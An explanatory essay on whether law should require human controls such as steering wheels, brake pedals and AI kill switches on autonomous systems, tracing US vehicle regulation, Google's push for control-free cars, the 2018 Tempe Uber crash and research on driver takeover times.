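# Should law require human control interfaces on highly autonomous AI systems?

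## What a human control is in law, and what it is for

A human control interface is any means by which a person can stop, steer, override or shut down an automated system. Examples include a car's brake pedal and a company's procedure for taking an AI model offline. For about a century, nobody had to argue for such controls in cars, because nobody could drive a car without a steering wheel and pedals. Designers can now leave human controls out of self-driving cars and AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so legislators have to decide whether to require them.

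In July 2026, US legislators proposed requiring a human control on one kind of autonomous system, and regulators waived several on another. On July 23 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would oblige developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). No one currently guarantees that these systems have an off switch. A week later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces vehicle safety rules, let the company Zoox sell rides in a robotaxi with no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, as Axios reported in *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Both decisions could be right, depending on who would hold the control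 and what that person could do with it.

### Who holds the control

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) sets out the rather narrow definition of "manually operated driving controls" in US regulations. They are controls that an occupant uses for real-time, sustained manipulation of the vehicle's heading or speed, placed where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. A steering wheel and pedals count, but an emergency-stop button on the cabin wall probably does not, because a single press is not sustained manipulation. A car could therefore have no driving controls in the legal sense and still let its passenger stop it.

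The person holding the control may also be a remote operator. SAE International, an engineering body whose vocabulary regulators borrow, distinguishes two kinds of remote work. In remote driving, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, a person elsewhere takes over the whole driving task. In remote assistance, the person only tells a stuck vehicle where to go, and the software keeps driving. A remote assistant is therefore badly placed to save a child who runs into the road.

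The company that runs a fleet or a service has a much broader control, because it can change or withdraw the software on every vehicle at once. Makers of automated vehicles have carried out some recalls this way, through over-the-air updates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). An AI developer uses a similar control when it cuts off access to a model.

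The state comes last, and its control is usually a legal power to order a company to stop, which the company obeys using its own technical means. The conditions of the Zoox exemption include both remote and state control. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that trained remote assistants must be available at all times and that NHTSA can order every vehicle off the road if it identifies an imminent safety risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would pair the developer's shutdown capability with a power for the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use. In both cases, the order can achieve only what the company is technically able to do.

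### What the control is for

A person can use a control to avert harm within seconds. The brake pedal is the standard example, and it works only if somebody is watching, recognises the danger and has a foot near the pedal. Much of the argument over steering wheels in self-driving cars is about whether anyone in the cabin still meets those conditions after the software has driven for an hour.

A control can also end a recurring fault. Every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software, so a mistake made in Phoenix can happen again in Austin the next morning. A passenger who brakes in time protects only that car. Ending the fault requires someone who can see the pattern and act on the whole fleet, which in practice means the company or a regulator. They have more time than the passenger, though not unlimited time. NHTSA's defect investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the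 Congressional Research Service. NHTSA can act faster when the vehicle is already running under a permission the agency granted. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, writes in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* that when automated research vehicles running under temporary waivers had safety incidents, the agency suspended the vehicle involved and similar ones until the operator understood the incident and had corrected or reduced the risk.

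The remaining purpose of a human control is to settle who is answerable. The police can ticket a person behind the wheel, and a victim can sue them. New York still prohibits any vehicle from operating on public roads without a person behind the wheel, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. Such a rule puts a responsible human on every trip, even if that person never touches the controls.

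It is harder to judge whether this saves lives. People who expect to pay for a crash tend to take more care, which improves safety if they are able to prevent the crash. If they aren't, they are blamed anyway, and the company that wrote the software has somewhat less reason to fix it.

People who ask for a mandatory steering wheel may want it for any of these purposes, and each requires different evidence. Reaction times matter for emergency intervention. For a recurring fault, the relevant measure is how long it takes to halt a fleet. Answerability is a matter for courts and insurers. A steering wheel could prove useless in an emergency and still be a workable way to assign fault.

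### Cars that may hand back control and cars that never will

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the car may give a warning or brake in an emergency, at Level 1 it helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving while it is engaged, at least under set conditions, and SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls it an automated driving system (ADS). When conditions move outside a Level 3 car's limits, the driver has to take over again. A Level 4 car never needs the driver to take over, because if it cannot continue, it brings itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 car would do the same on any road, but none is on sale.

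The legal argument about in-cabin controls begins at the border between Levels 3 and 4. SAE calls the person in a Level 3 car the "fallback-ready user", according to the table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, and nobody could fill that role without a wheel or pedals. The border is slightly blurred because the 2021 revision of the levels, Autonomous Vehicle International reports, allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to occupants at Level 4. But the levels still differ in whether safety depends on a person responding. A designer can seriously propose removing the wheel only if it does not. Even then, the Congressional Research Service found that most Level 4 deployments up to March 2026 used cars with conventional controls, which spared their operators any conflict with federal rules.

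### How US law regulates a vehicle

Those rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which every new vehicle must meet unless NHTSA exempts it. Many were written decades ago on the assumption that a human would be driving. Sidley gives three examples: the braking standard, No. 135, requires a foot control for the service brakes, which slow the car in normal driving; No. 111 requires rear-view mirrors; and No. 101 requires hand-operated controls.

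No federal standard covers how well the software drives. NHTSA acknowledged in its Zoox decision, quoted by Axios, that there are "no performance requirements" for an ADS that replaces a human driver. Part of the reason is that, under the U.S. Code's *Standards* section, every standard has to be workable in practice, serve a safety need and use objective terms. Writing an objective, repeatable test of good judgement in traffic is much harder than checking whether a car has a foot brake. NHTSA is only now starting on such a test, through a three-year, $5 million consortium announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

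The agency does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the standards, as Owens explains. Many other countries instead use "type approval", in which an authority examines a design first. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) forbids a manufacturer to issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA (2020) has held that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own testing, and that a manufacturer need not design its vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it.

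This leaves room for dispute about what a car without controls must have. Zoox argued in a letter to NHTSA that the agency had already recognised that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls are not required. However, Zoox understood the agency's position to be that only an exemption could resolve the ambiguity. Axios reports that Tesla has not sought approval for its driverless two-seat Cybercab and is now unlikely to do so.

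Enforcement comes mostly afterwards. The FMVSS cover a fairly small part of a vehicle, but the whole vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk to safety. If NHTSA finds such a risk or a breach of a standard, it can require a recall, and the maker must pay for the remedy. The Congressional Research Service lists recalls of automated vehicles for software errors, braking problems and technology that operated outside its intended conditions. A recall is therefore a control of the second kind, because it can correct a recurring fault but can't help the first person who encounters it.

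A maker that wants to depart from a standard openly can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four possible grounds:

- substantial economic hardship, for a maker of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year;
- the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature;
- the development or field evaluation of a low-emission vehicle;
- an overall safety level at least equal to that of vehicles that comply.

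Exemptions on the last three grounds are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, and each runs for at most two years before renewal. NHTSA may attach conditions, which bind the exempted vehicles for as long as they exist, and may end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest. A regulator can thus exchange one control for another by waiving the pedal in return for remote staff and a stop order.

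All of this concerns the vehicle, while states govern its operation. They license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, and decide who is liable and who must insure. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, with differing rules on permits and on whether a backup driver must sit in the car. Where a federal standard is in force, a state may regulate the same aspect of performance only with an identical standard. A state therefore cannot write its own braking standard for new cars, but it can require a licensed person in the seat. Sidley's lawyers think the federal rules leave states considerable room. Smart Cities Dive reported that even with its federal exemption, Zoox had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides.

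Under a clause of the federal statute, a maker that complies with every standard can still be sued at common law. A pedestrian injured by a car without a steering wheel would therefore have somebody to sue, which weakens the case for keeping the wheel mainly so that somebody can be held to blame.

### When a required control is only theater

Safety theater is a required measure that gives an appearance of control without lowering expected harm. NHTSA has long had this worry, and Owens wrote that the agency needs data and sound science so that its standards improve safety "instead of merely providing a false sense of security". He was thinking of early air bags, which NHTSA mandated while it lacked important information about them. They killed or seriously injured many people who sat too close to the steering wheel, particularly women.

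To make the definition testable, compare the same vehicles on the same roads with the requirement and without it. The benefit of a required control is roughly

*benefit = N × p × L − C*

where *N* is the number of dangerous situations in which the control could help, *p* is the share of them in which its holder notices, acts in time and finds that it works, *L* is the average harm averted, and *C* is whatever harm the control adds, through mistaken stops, misuse or the carelessness of people who trust it too much. If the result is zero or less, and people nevertheless take the control for protection, the requirement is theater. To take invented figures, suppose a remote stop button could help in 100 emergencies a year and staff reach it in time in two. The button then averts two harms, and those two have to outweigh the crashes caused by cars that stop in live traffic for no reason.

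NHTSA has worked through an easy case. FMVSS No. 102 requires a display that shows the driver which gear the car is in, because drivers who mistake the gear cause crashes. In a car that nobody inside can drive, the software holds that information and does the shifting, so *N* is zero, and in March 2026 the agency proposed to drop the requirement for such cars. It would keep the display in any car that has manual controls, with or without an ADS. The identical piece of equipment prevents crashes in one car and does nothing in the other, so the test has to be applied to a requirement in its setting and cannot be applied to a device in the abstract. (The display is perhaps better described as a leftover than as theater, since few passengers would feel safer for seeing it.)

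A brake pedal in a self-driving car is a much harder case. *N* is certainly above zero, because automated cars do get into danger, so the answer depends on *p*, which nobody can infer from the presence of a pedal. The exemption procedure does not measure *p* either. Its test of equal overall safety resembles the comparison above, but according to Axios, NHTSA considers only the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal. That shows whether the brakes are good, but not whether the software applies them when an attentive person would have. A regulator would need to know that before dismissing the pedal as theater.

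## 2012–2016: California requires a wheel and pedals and Google asks to leave them out

California's legislators had little evidence on that point when they passed *SB 1298* (2012), one of the first state laws on self-driving cars. During tests, someone chosen by the manufacturer had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be capable of taking "immediate manual control" if the technology failed. Before the public could use a car, its manufacturer had to certify that the operator could take control in several ways, including through the brake, the accelerator pedal or the steering wheel. The car also had to alert the operator to a failure, and then either require the operator to take over or be able to stop if nobody did.

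The same law also covered cars with nobody inside. If the driver's seat was empty, the operator was whoever had engaged the technology. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to write safety standards for vehicles with or without a driver, and it could require a driver if it found that safety depended on having one. The legislators did not explain how a remote operator would take control through a brake pedal.

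### Google's commuters stop watching the road

In the autumn of 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, for the freeway part of their commute. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published by the project that has since become Waymo, describes the trial. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the software on. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were filming them. They found the commute much less tiring, but they stopped watching the road, and one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

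In 2017 Waymo showed reporters footage of employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017) reported that two former engineers recalled employees climbing into the back seat, and out of an open window, while the software drove.

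Google had seen highway driving as a quick way to get a product on the market. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said the company gave up the idea a couple of days after the napping incident. It was worried about the handover, when an automated system passes control to a person. Drivers who had stopped paying attention no longer knew what was happening around them, so an alarm might rouse them without making them fit to drive. Waymo also cited outside research, including a study for NHTSA in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control.

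Waymo's account of the trial omits the number of volunteers and how often they looked away, and the company has dated the tests to both 2012 and 2013. By the time Google described the trial publicly, it also had an interest in the result, since it wanted regulators to accept cars without controls. The evidence is still fairly persuasive, since Google gave up a product because of the finding and the volunteers had reasons to pay attention. Ordinary buyers, with no camera on them and no employer to impress, would probably not have done better. In the formula above, *p* was low even among people who had a wheel and pedals and had signed a promise to use them.

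### The prototype gets a temporary wheel

In May 2014 Google announced a car that would never hand over control to a human driver. Google's *Just press go* described a two-seat prototype, capped at 25 mph, with buttons to start and stop but no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. The Independent's *Google unveils plans for first self-driving cars* reported that occupants could still stop the car in an emergency with a red "e-stop" button.

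California filed its testing rules the same month, and they took effect in September. The California Code of Regulations (2014) required a test driver who either controlled the vehicle or actively monitored it and could take over "immediate physical control". The NZ Herald reported that the DMV took this to mean a steering wheel and both pedals. Google could have tested on private roads or outside the state, but chose to build a small, temporary set of controls. In 2015 Google announced in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that the cars would go onto public roads with safety drivers and a removable wheel and pedals.

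Test drivers did sometimes need the wheel and pedals. Robohub (2016) relayed figures that project leader Chris Urmson had published for the whole test fleet, which also included modified Lexus cars. Drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times, and Google judged that in 13 of those cases the car would otherwise have hit something. Eight of the 13 occurred over about 53,000 miles in three months of 2014, or one every 6,600 miles, and the other five over about 370,000 miles in 2015, or one every 74,000 miles.

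Google made these judgements about its own cars. Of the 13 contacts, two would have been with traffic cones, and another driver's recklessness caused three. Even if the count is discounted heavily for these reasons, a required control was preventing collisions. Unlike the commuters, the people using it were employed to watch the road. *N* was also shrinking as the software improved, so the wheel became less useful with each year of testing.

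### California's draft of December 2015

The testing rules covered only the manufacturers' own drivers. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015), a draft dated December 16, proposed rules for cars used by the public. An operator would need a driver's licence and a special certificate, earned through training by the manufacturer. The operator would have to monitor the car at all times, be able to take over immediately, and be responsible for every traffic violation, apparently including those caused by the software.

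The Los Angeles Times reported in *Who's the driver of that Google car* (2016) that the draft required a steering wheel. The text never mentions one, but the requirement followed from two provisions. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars met the 2012 law, which listed a brake, accelerator pedal and steering wheel. The DMV also refused to approve any vehicle "capable of operation without the presence of an operator inside". Read literally, that would have barred any car able to drive itself empty, even one with full controls and a licensed driver at them.

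The California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) explains that manufacturers needed more experience testing driverless vehicles before the public could use them, and that the department would write separate rules for such vehicles later. Until then, a driver who could take control when needed would be the safeguard. The DMV does not seem to have relied entirely on the driver, since manufacturers also had to describe how the car would stop safely if the driver failed to take over.

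The draft would at least have produced some evidence. Under three-year permits, manufacturers could have leased the cars but not sold them, and would have had to report every month how often operators switched the software off because of an imminent danger. These reports would have counted takeovers but missed most of the cases in which an operator looking at a phone should have taken over. A regulator needs both numbers to estimate *p*.

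Fortune (2015) reported that Google was "gravely disappointed" and had accused the state of putting a ceiling on the technology. Urmson complained, in a post quoted by The Next Web (2015), that the draft excluded people who need to get around but cannot drive. Requiring a licensed driver does harm these people, and a calculation of crashes averted does not include that harm.

Consumer Watchdog, a Los Angeles advocacy group, had asked for such a rule and welcomed the draft. Its spokesman, John Simpson, said a self-driving car needs a wheel, pedals and a licensed driver "capable of taking over if something goes wrong". The draft had not become law by March 2017, when the California DMV (2017) was still proposing rules for public deployment.

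### Google's request to NHTSA

Looser rules in California would not have been enough for Google to sell its car, because the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) also govern a vehicle's equipment. On November 12, 2015, a month before the state's draft rules, Urmson wrote to NHTSA asking it to confirm that the FMVSS did not require a foot brake, a hand-operated headlamp switch or a manual way to cancel the turn signals in a car that only software could drive (Google, 2015).

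Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google's car had no such occupant, so Google suggested that NHTSA either treat provisions that mention a driver as inapplicable or treat the software as the driver. For the dashboard warning lights, Google instead asked NHTSA to treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the "driver".

The most important requirement was the foot brake in FMVSS No. 135. Google argued that the standard exists to ensure safe braking, and that its foot-control clause only specifies where to put a human driver's brake. NHTSA had interpreted old standards by their purpose before. One rule barred the engine starter from working while the car was in gear. Read literally, it would have outlawed a Toyota hybrid whose engine restarts by itself, but in 1999 the agency decided that the rule did not prohibit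 the design.

Google also quoted a 2001 statement in which NHTSA wrote that the foot-control clause was "overly restrictive" and had been added to the standard for harmonization, not because of any engineering need. The statement supports Google's case, but less strongly than Google wanted. NHTSA was then making it easier to adapt cars for drivers with disabilities, so the alternative to a foot control was another control that the driver could work, and the agency had not considered a car in which nobody could brake.

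Google also argued that automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA encouraged, already applies the brakes without anyone pressing a pedal. But cars with that feature still have a pedal, so they comply with the clause.

### The software becomes the driver and the pedal stays

NHTSA (2016) replied on February 4 and agreed to treat the software as the driver. The press took this as the main news, and a Reuters report carried in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) called it a major boost. Paul Hemmersbaugh, the agency's chief counsel, wrote that if no occupant can drive the car, the agency should rather count as its driver "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" actually drives it.

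Despite the concession, Google still had to show that its software met standards written for a human being. Clause S5.3.1 of FMVSS No. 135 states that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google's car had no foot control, and NHTSA observed that the software had no feet to operate one. An agency can clarify a term through interpretation but cannot change clear language that way, so NHTSA would have to amend the standard through a formal rulemaking to remove the clause. It did not propose to do so until 2026. In the meantime, Google could apply for an exemption.

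NHTSA was certainly stretching the definition of "driver", which was arguably clear language too, since a computer is not an occupant and does not sit behind a steering control. The agency reasoned, in effect, that nobody in this car met the definition, so it had to supply a driver before it could apply the many provisions that mention one. The foot-control clause has no such gap, because any car either has a foot control or lacks one. That distinction is defensible, though NHTSA said it would consider rewriting the definition.

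The exact wording decided the other requests as well.

| Subject | What the standard asks for | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Service brakes (No. 135) | A foot control | The car does not comply; Google needs a rule change or an exemption |
| Headlamp beams (No. 108) | A switch that the driver's hand or foot can work | The same |
| Turn signals (No. 108) | Cancellation by steering wheel rotation and by a manual control | Automatic cancellation fits the intent, but the manual control is an express requirement |
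| Shifting out of park (No. 114) | A service brake "depressed" first | No human foot is necessary, but NHTSA needs a way to test the software |
| Rear view (No. 111) | Mirrors and a camera image for the driver | Sensors may inform the software, but NHTSA has no test for this |
| Stability control (No. 126) | Tests that measure the steering wheel's angle | Google cannot certify to these procedures without a wheel |

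Even where a rule's wording fitted a car without controls, NHTSA also would not accept that the car complied until the agency had a way to test this. NHTSA (2020) dropped this position and acknowledged that it had "imposed major design restrictions".

In its reply, NHTSA agreed with Google that no FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel. The drafters had assumed there would be one when they defined the driver, described how turn signals cancel and specified how to measure steering for the stability tests. Federal law did expressly require a brake pedal. This distinction made little practical difference in 2016, because a car without a wheel still could not pass the existing procedures, but it affected what a regulator would have to change. Leaving out the wheel called for new definitions and tests, while leaving out the pedal meant repealing a direct requirement.

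NHTSA's reply applied only to the facts in Google's letter, and the agency could revise it. NHTSA treats all such replies as guidance without the force of law.

### Whether an occupant's control could do harm

Google argued that in-cabin controls were dangerous as well as unnecessary, because an occupant might, on purpose or by accident, brake, steer or switch off the lights against the software's decisions. This is a claim about *C*, the harm that a control adds. If it is right, a mandatory brake pedal could reduce safety while appearing to provide it.

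Google offered little evidence that occupants would wrongly override the car, and its letter reports no case of it. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson*, repeated the claim to a Senate committee in March and supported it with research on drivers who unexpectedly have to resume driving. Those drivers were responding to an alert, whereas a Level 4 car never prompts its passengers to take over. The commuters of 2012 are also weak evidence, because they failed to act, for example by sleeping at the wheel, and did not override the car.

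The danger is still plausible. A passenger who looks up from a phone, sees a truck alongside and stamps on the brake could cause a crash that the software would have avoided. To judge how much this matters, NHTSA would have needed an estimate of how often passengers would make this mistake and how often they would be right to brake.

Google's own designs also suggest a narrower objection than the one in its letter. The 2014 prototype had a stop button, and by 2017 Waymo's minivans had a button that made the car pull over at the next opportunity. The minivan's button lets the passenger stop the car but leaves the software to choose where. This probably avoids most of the harm Google feared, though it is too slow to save a pedestrian.

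In five footnotes, NHTSA suggested that Google reconsider its view that a pedal or other control "may never be needed in any circumstance" and that leaving it out carried no risk of harm. The agency wrote that Google might be able to show that some standards were unnecessary for its design, but had not yet done so. NHTSA also encouraged Google to put the warning light for stability-control faults where at least one passenger could see it, so that worried passengers could refuse the ride or alert the company.

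Consumer groups thought the agency had conceded too much. The Center for Auto Safety titled its response "NHTSA's, Google's War on Drivers", according to its *NHTSA Tells Google Computers can Qualify as Drivers*. Consumer Watchdog cited Google's own reports to the DMV, which showed that test drivers or the software had ended automated driving 119 times because the sensors misperceived something, such as overhanging branches, and 55 times because of an unwanted manoeuvre, such as coming too close to a parked car. Simpson concluded that the cars could not manage many routine traffic situations without human intervention. He had already called on Google to release its technical data and videos of the incidents.

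These figures show that the software of 2015 often needed help, but they come from cars with test drivers, and a passenger might not have provided that help. They are still evidence against Google's assumption that the software's decision would always be the better one, because Google itself judged that the human had been right to interfere 13 times in about 14 months. NHTSA therefore had good reason to keep requiring the pedal until Google produced better evidence.

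Urmson also asked Congress to let the Secretary of Transportation approve new designs that were at least as safe as existing federal standards required. He told senators that some of those standards could make a fully self-driving car less safe.

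## 2018: the Tempe crash and the evidence on people asked to take over

Two years after Urmson's testimony, a self-driving car with all the usual controls killed a pedestrian. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph. Uber was using the SUV to test its automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and had a steering wheel, pedals and a red knob for switching the software off.

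The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar registers Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
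| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a bicycle in its path and an emergency, and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
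| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has steered | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The sensors worked, with radar detecting Herzberg from about 350 feet away. The software tracked an object at her position until the impact but never classified it as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, whom they encountered routinely.

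The braking rules then wasted most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, the software waited for one second. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard. The operator was supposed to use that second to take over, but the software did not alert her that it was waiting. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. When the alarm sounded in Tempe, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

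The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

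### A working wheel and nobody watching

The steering and brakes worked when Vasquez used them, so the human safeguard failed because she noticed the danger too late. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, while her phone account was streaming a television show.

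The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also examined why nobody had corrected it. Uber told operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and pointed a camera at them. Supervisors rarely watched the footage, though between April 2017 and February 2018 they used it to catch 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, so that it could run more cars.

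An Arizona executive order signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the vehicles could reach a minimal risk condition, but companies that kept an operator in the car did not have to submit a statement. The state had no process for checking these statements, so requiring one from Uber might not have changed much. Still, the order shows how a human control can substitute for scrutiny of the software.

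Uber's engineers seem to have made a similar substitution. They called the operator the primary countermeasure in an emergency, and a one-second delay before emergency braking would have been much harder to defend in a car with nobody to take over. If they did make that substitution, the harm caused by their trust in the operator counts towards *C*, the harm that a control adds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

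By 2018 it was well known that a machine that usually works is hard to supervise. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined the problem in factories, power plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle abnormal situations, which need the most skill, without the routine work that used to keep those skills in practice.

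A practised plant operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then has to correct. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing, and someone who has to step in at once acts on very little information. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the plant's state.

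Bainbridge concluded from earlier vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

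Uber did nearly the opposite when it suppressed automatic braking in an emergency and left the response to a person. But Bainbridge's argument does not fully explain the Tempe crash. Nothing suggests that Vasquez had forgotten how to brake, and streaming a television show is different from losing concentration after half an hour of trying to pay attention. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails.

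Both descriptions can be true. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. She had learned from experience that she could look away, which was usually true.

As the software improves, *p* probably falls along with *N*, because people stop expecting emergencies. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. A test fleet can pay for that training, but car owners are unlikely to practise emergency takeovers every month.

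### How long people take to regain control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants, on how quickly drivers take over from automated driving. It defined takeover time as the interval between an alarm or hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, and means for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

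Comparisons within experiments are more informative because they hold other conditions fixed. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This fits Bainbridge's point about practice, but it also means repeated trials can make people look better prepared than they would be on the road.

Presenting the results in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individual drivers could take much longer than these averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. A regulator who allowed only 2.72 seconds would leave many slower drivers without enough time.

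The experiments also differ from ordinary driving. Only five of the 129 used a real car. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology with a fairly typical design. Participants worked on a memory task while the simulated car drove at 100 km/h on a motorway. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, they received a request to take over, which left them 7 seconds to avoid a collision. They knew how the system worked and never waited more than a minute for the request, whereas Vasquez had gone 19 minutes without an alert.

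However, drivers do not always respond more slowly in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because, like the monthly reports California once proposed, it leaves out missed takeovers.

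Drivers who have very little time to take over tend to react fast and then overreact, for example by braking or steering too sharply. Earlier warnings help only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulated, the recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. From the studies that gave enough data, the reviewers calculated that drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to begin responding and that the recommended warnings left a further 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

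Looking back at the road is only the first step in taking over control. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better awareness of the situation looked up and pressed the takeover switch sooner. But once the researchers accounted for another measure of the driver's state, awareness explained little more about when drivers began deliberate control.

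At 40 mph, a car travels 40 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600, or about 58.7 feet, every second. With the average takeover time, the distance covered before the driver does anything is

*58.7 feet per second × 2.72 seconds ≈ 160 feet.*

Stopping from 40 mph then takes about 58 feet more at the 0.92 g of braking that police measured for the Volvo in Tempe, for a total of 218 feet. A driver holding a phone needs another 1.33 seconds, which adds 78 feet and brings the total to nearly 300. A driver who needed 17 seconds, like the slowest in the NHTSA study that Waymo cited, would travel almost 1,000 feet before responding.

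If an alarm had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, 350 feet away, an average driver could have had enough room to stop. But the software had not yet detected an emergency, and operators would soon have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded for every object the software could not reliably identify. Most takeover experiments study handovers that the software announces. In Tempe the software misinterpreted what was on the road and did not detect the need for human help until about a second before the crash. A required steering wheel is of little use in that kind of failure unless somebody is already watching the road.

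### What trained drivers and attention monitors can do

Some people do watch, and they prevent crashes. By Google's own count, its test drivers had prevented 13. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later, so she was a useful backup when warned. She had the same steering wheel at the time of the crash, but the software did not warn her to take over, and she failed to prevent it.

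Uber's wider record before the crash gives some support for using safety drivers. In about 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. In one of those two, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. That was probably better than hitting the oncoming vehicle, but it is also a small example of the harm that an intervention can add. These figures do not include the crashes that operators prevented, so nobody can calculate *p* from them.

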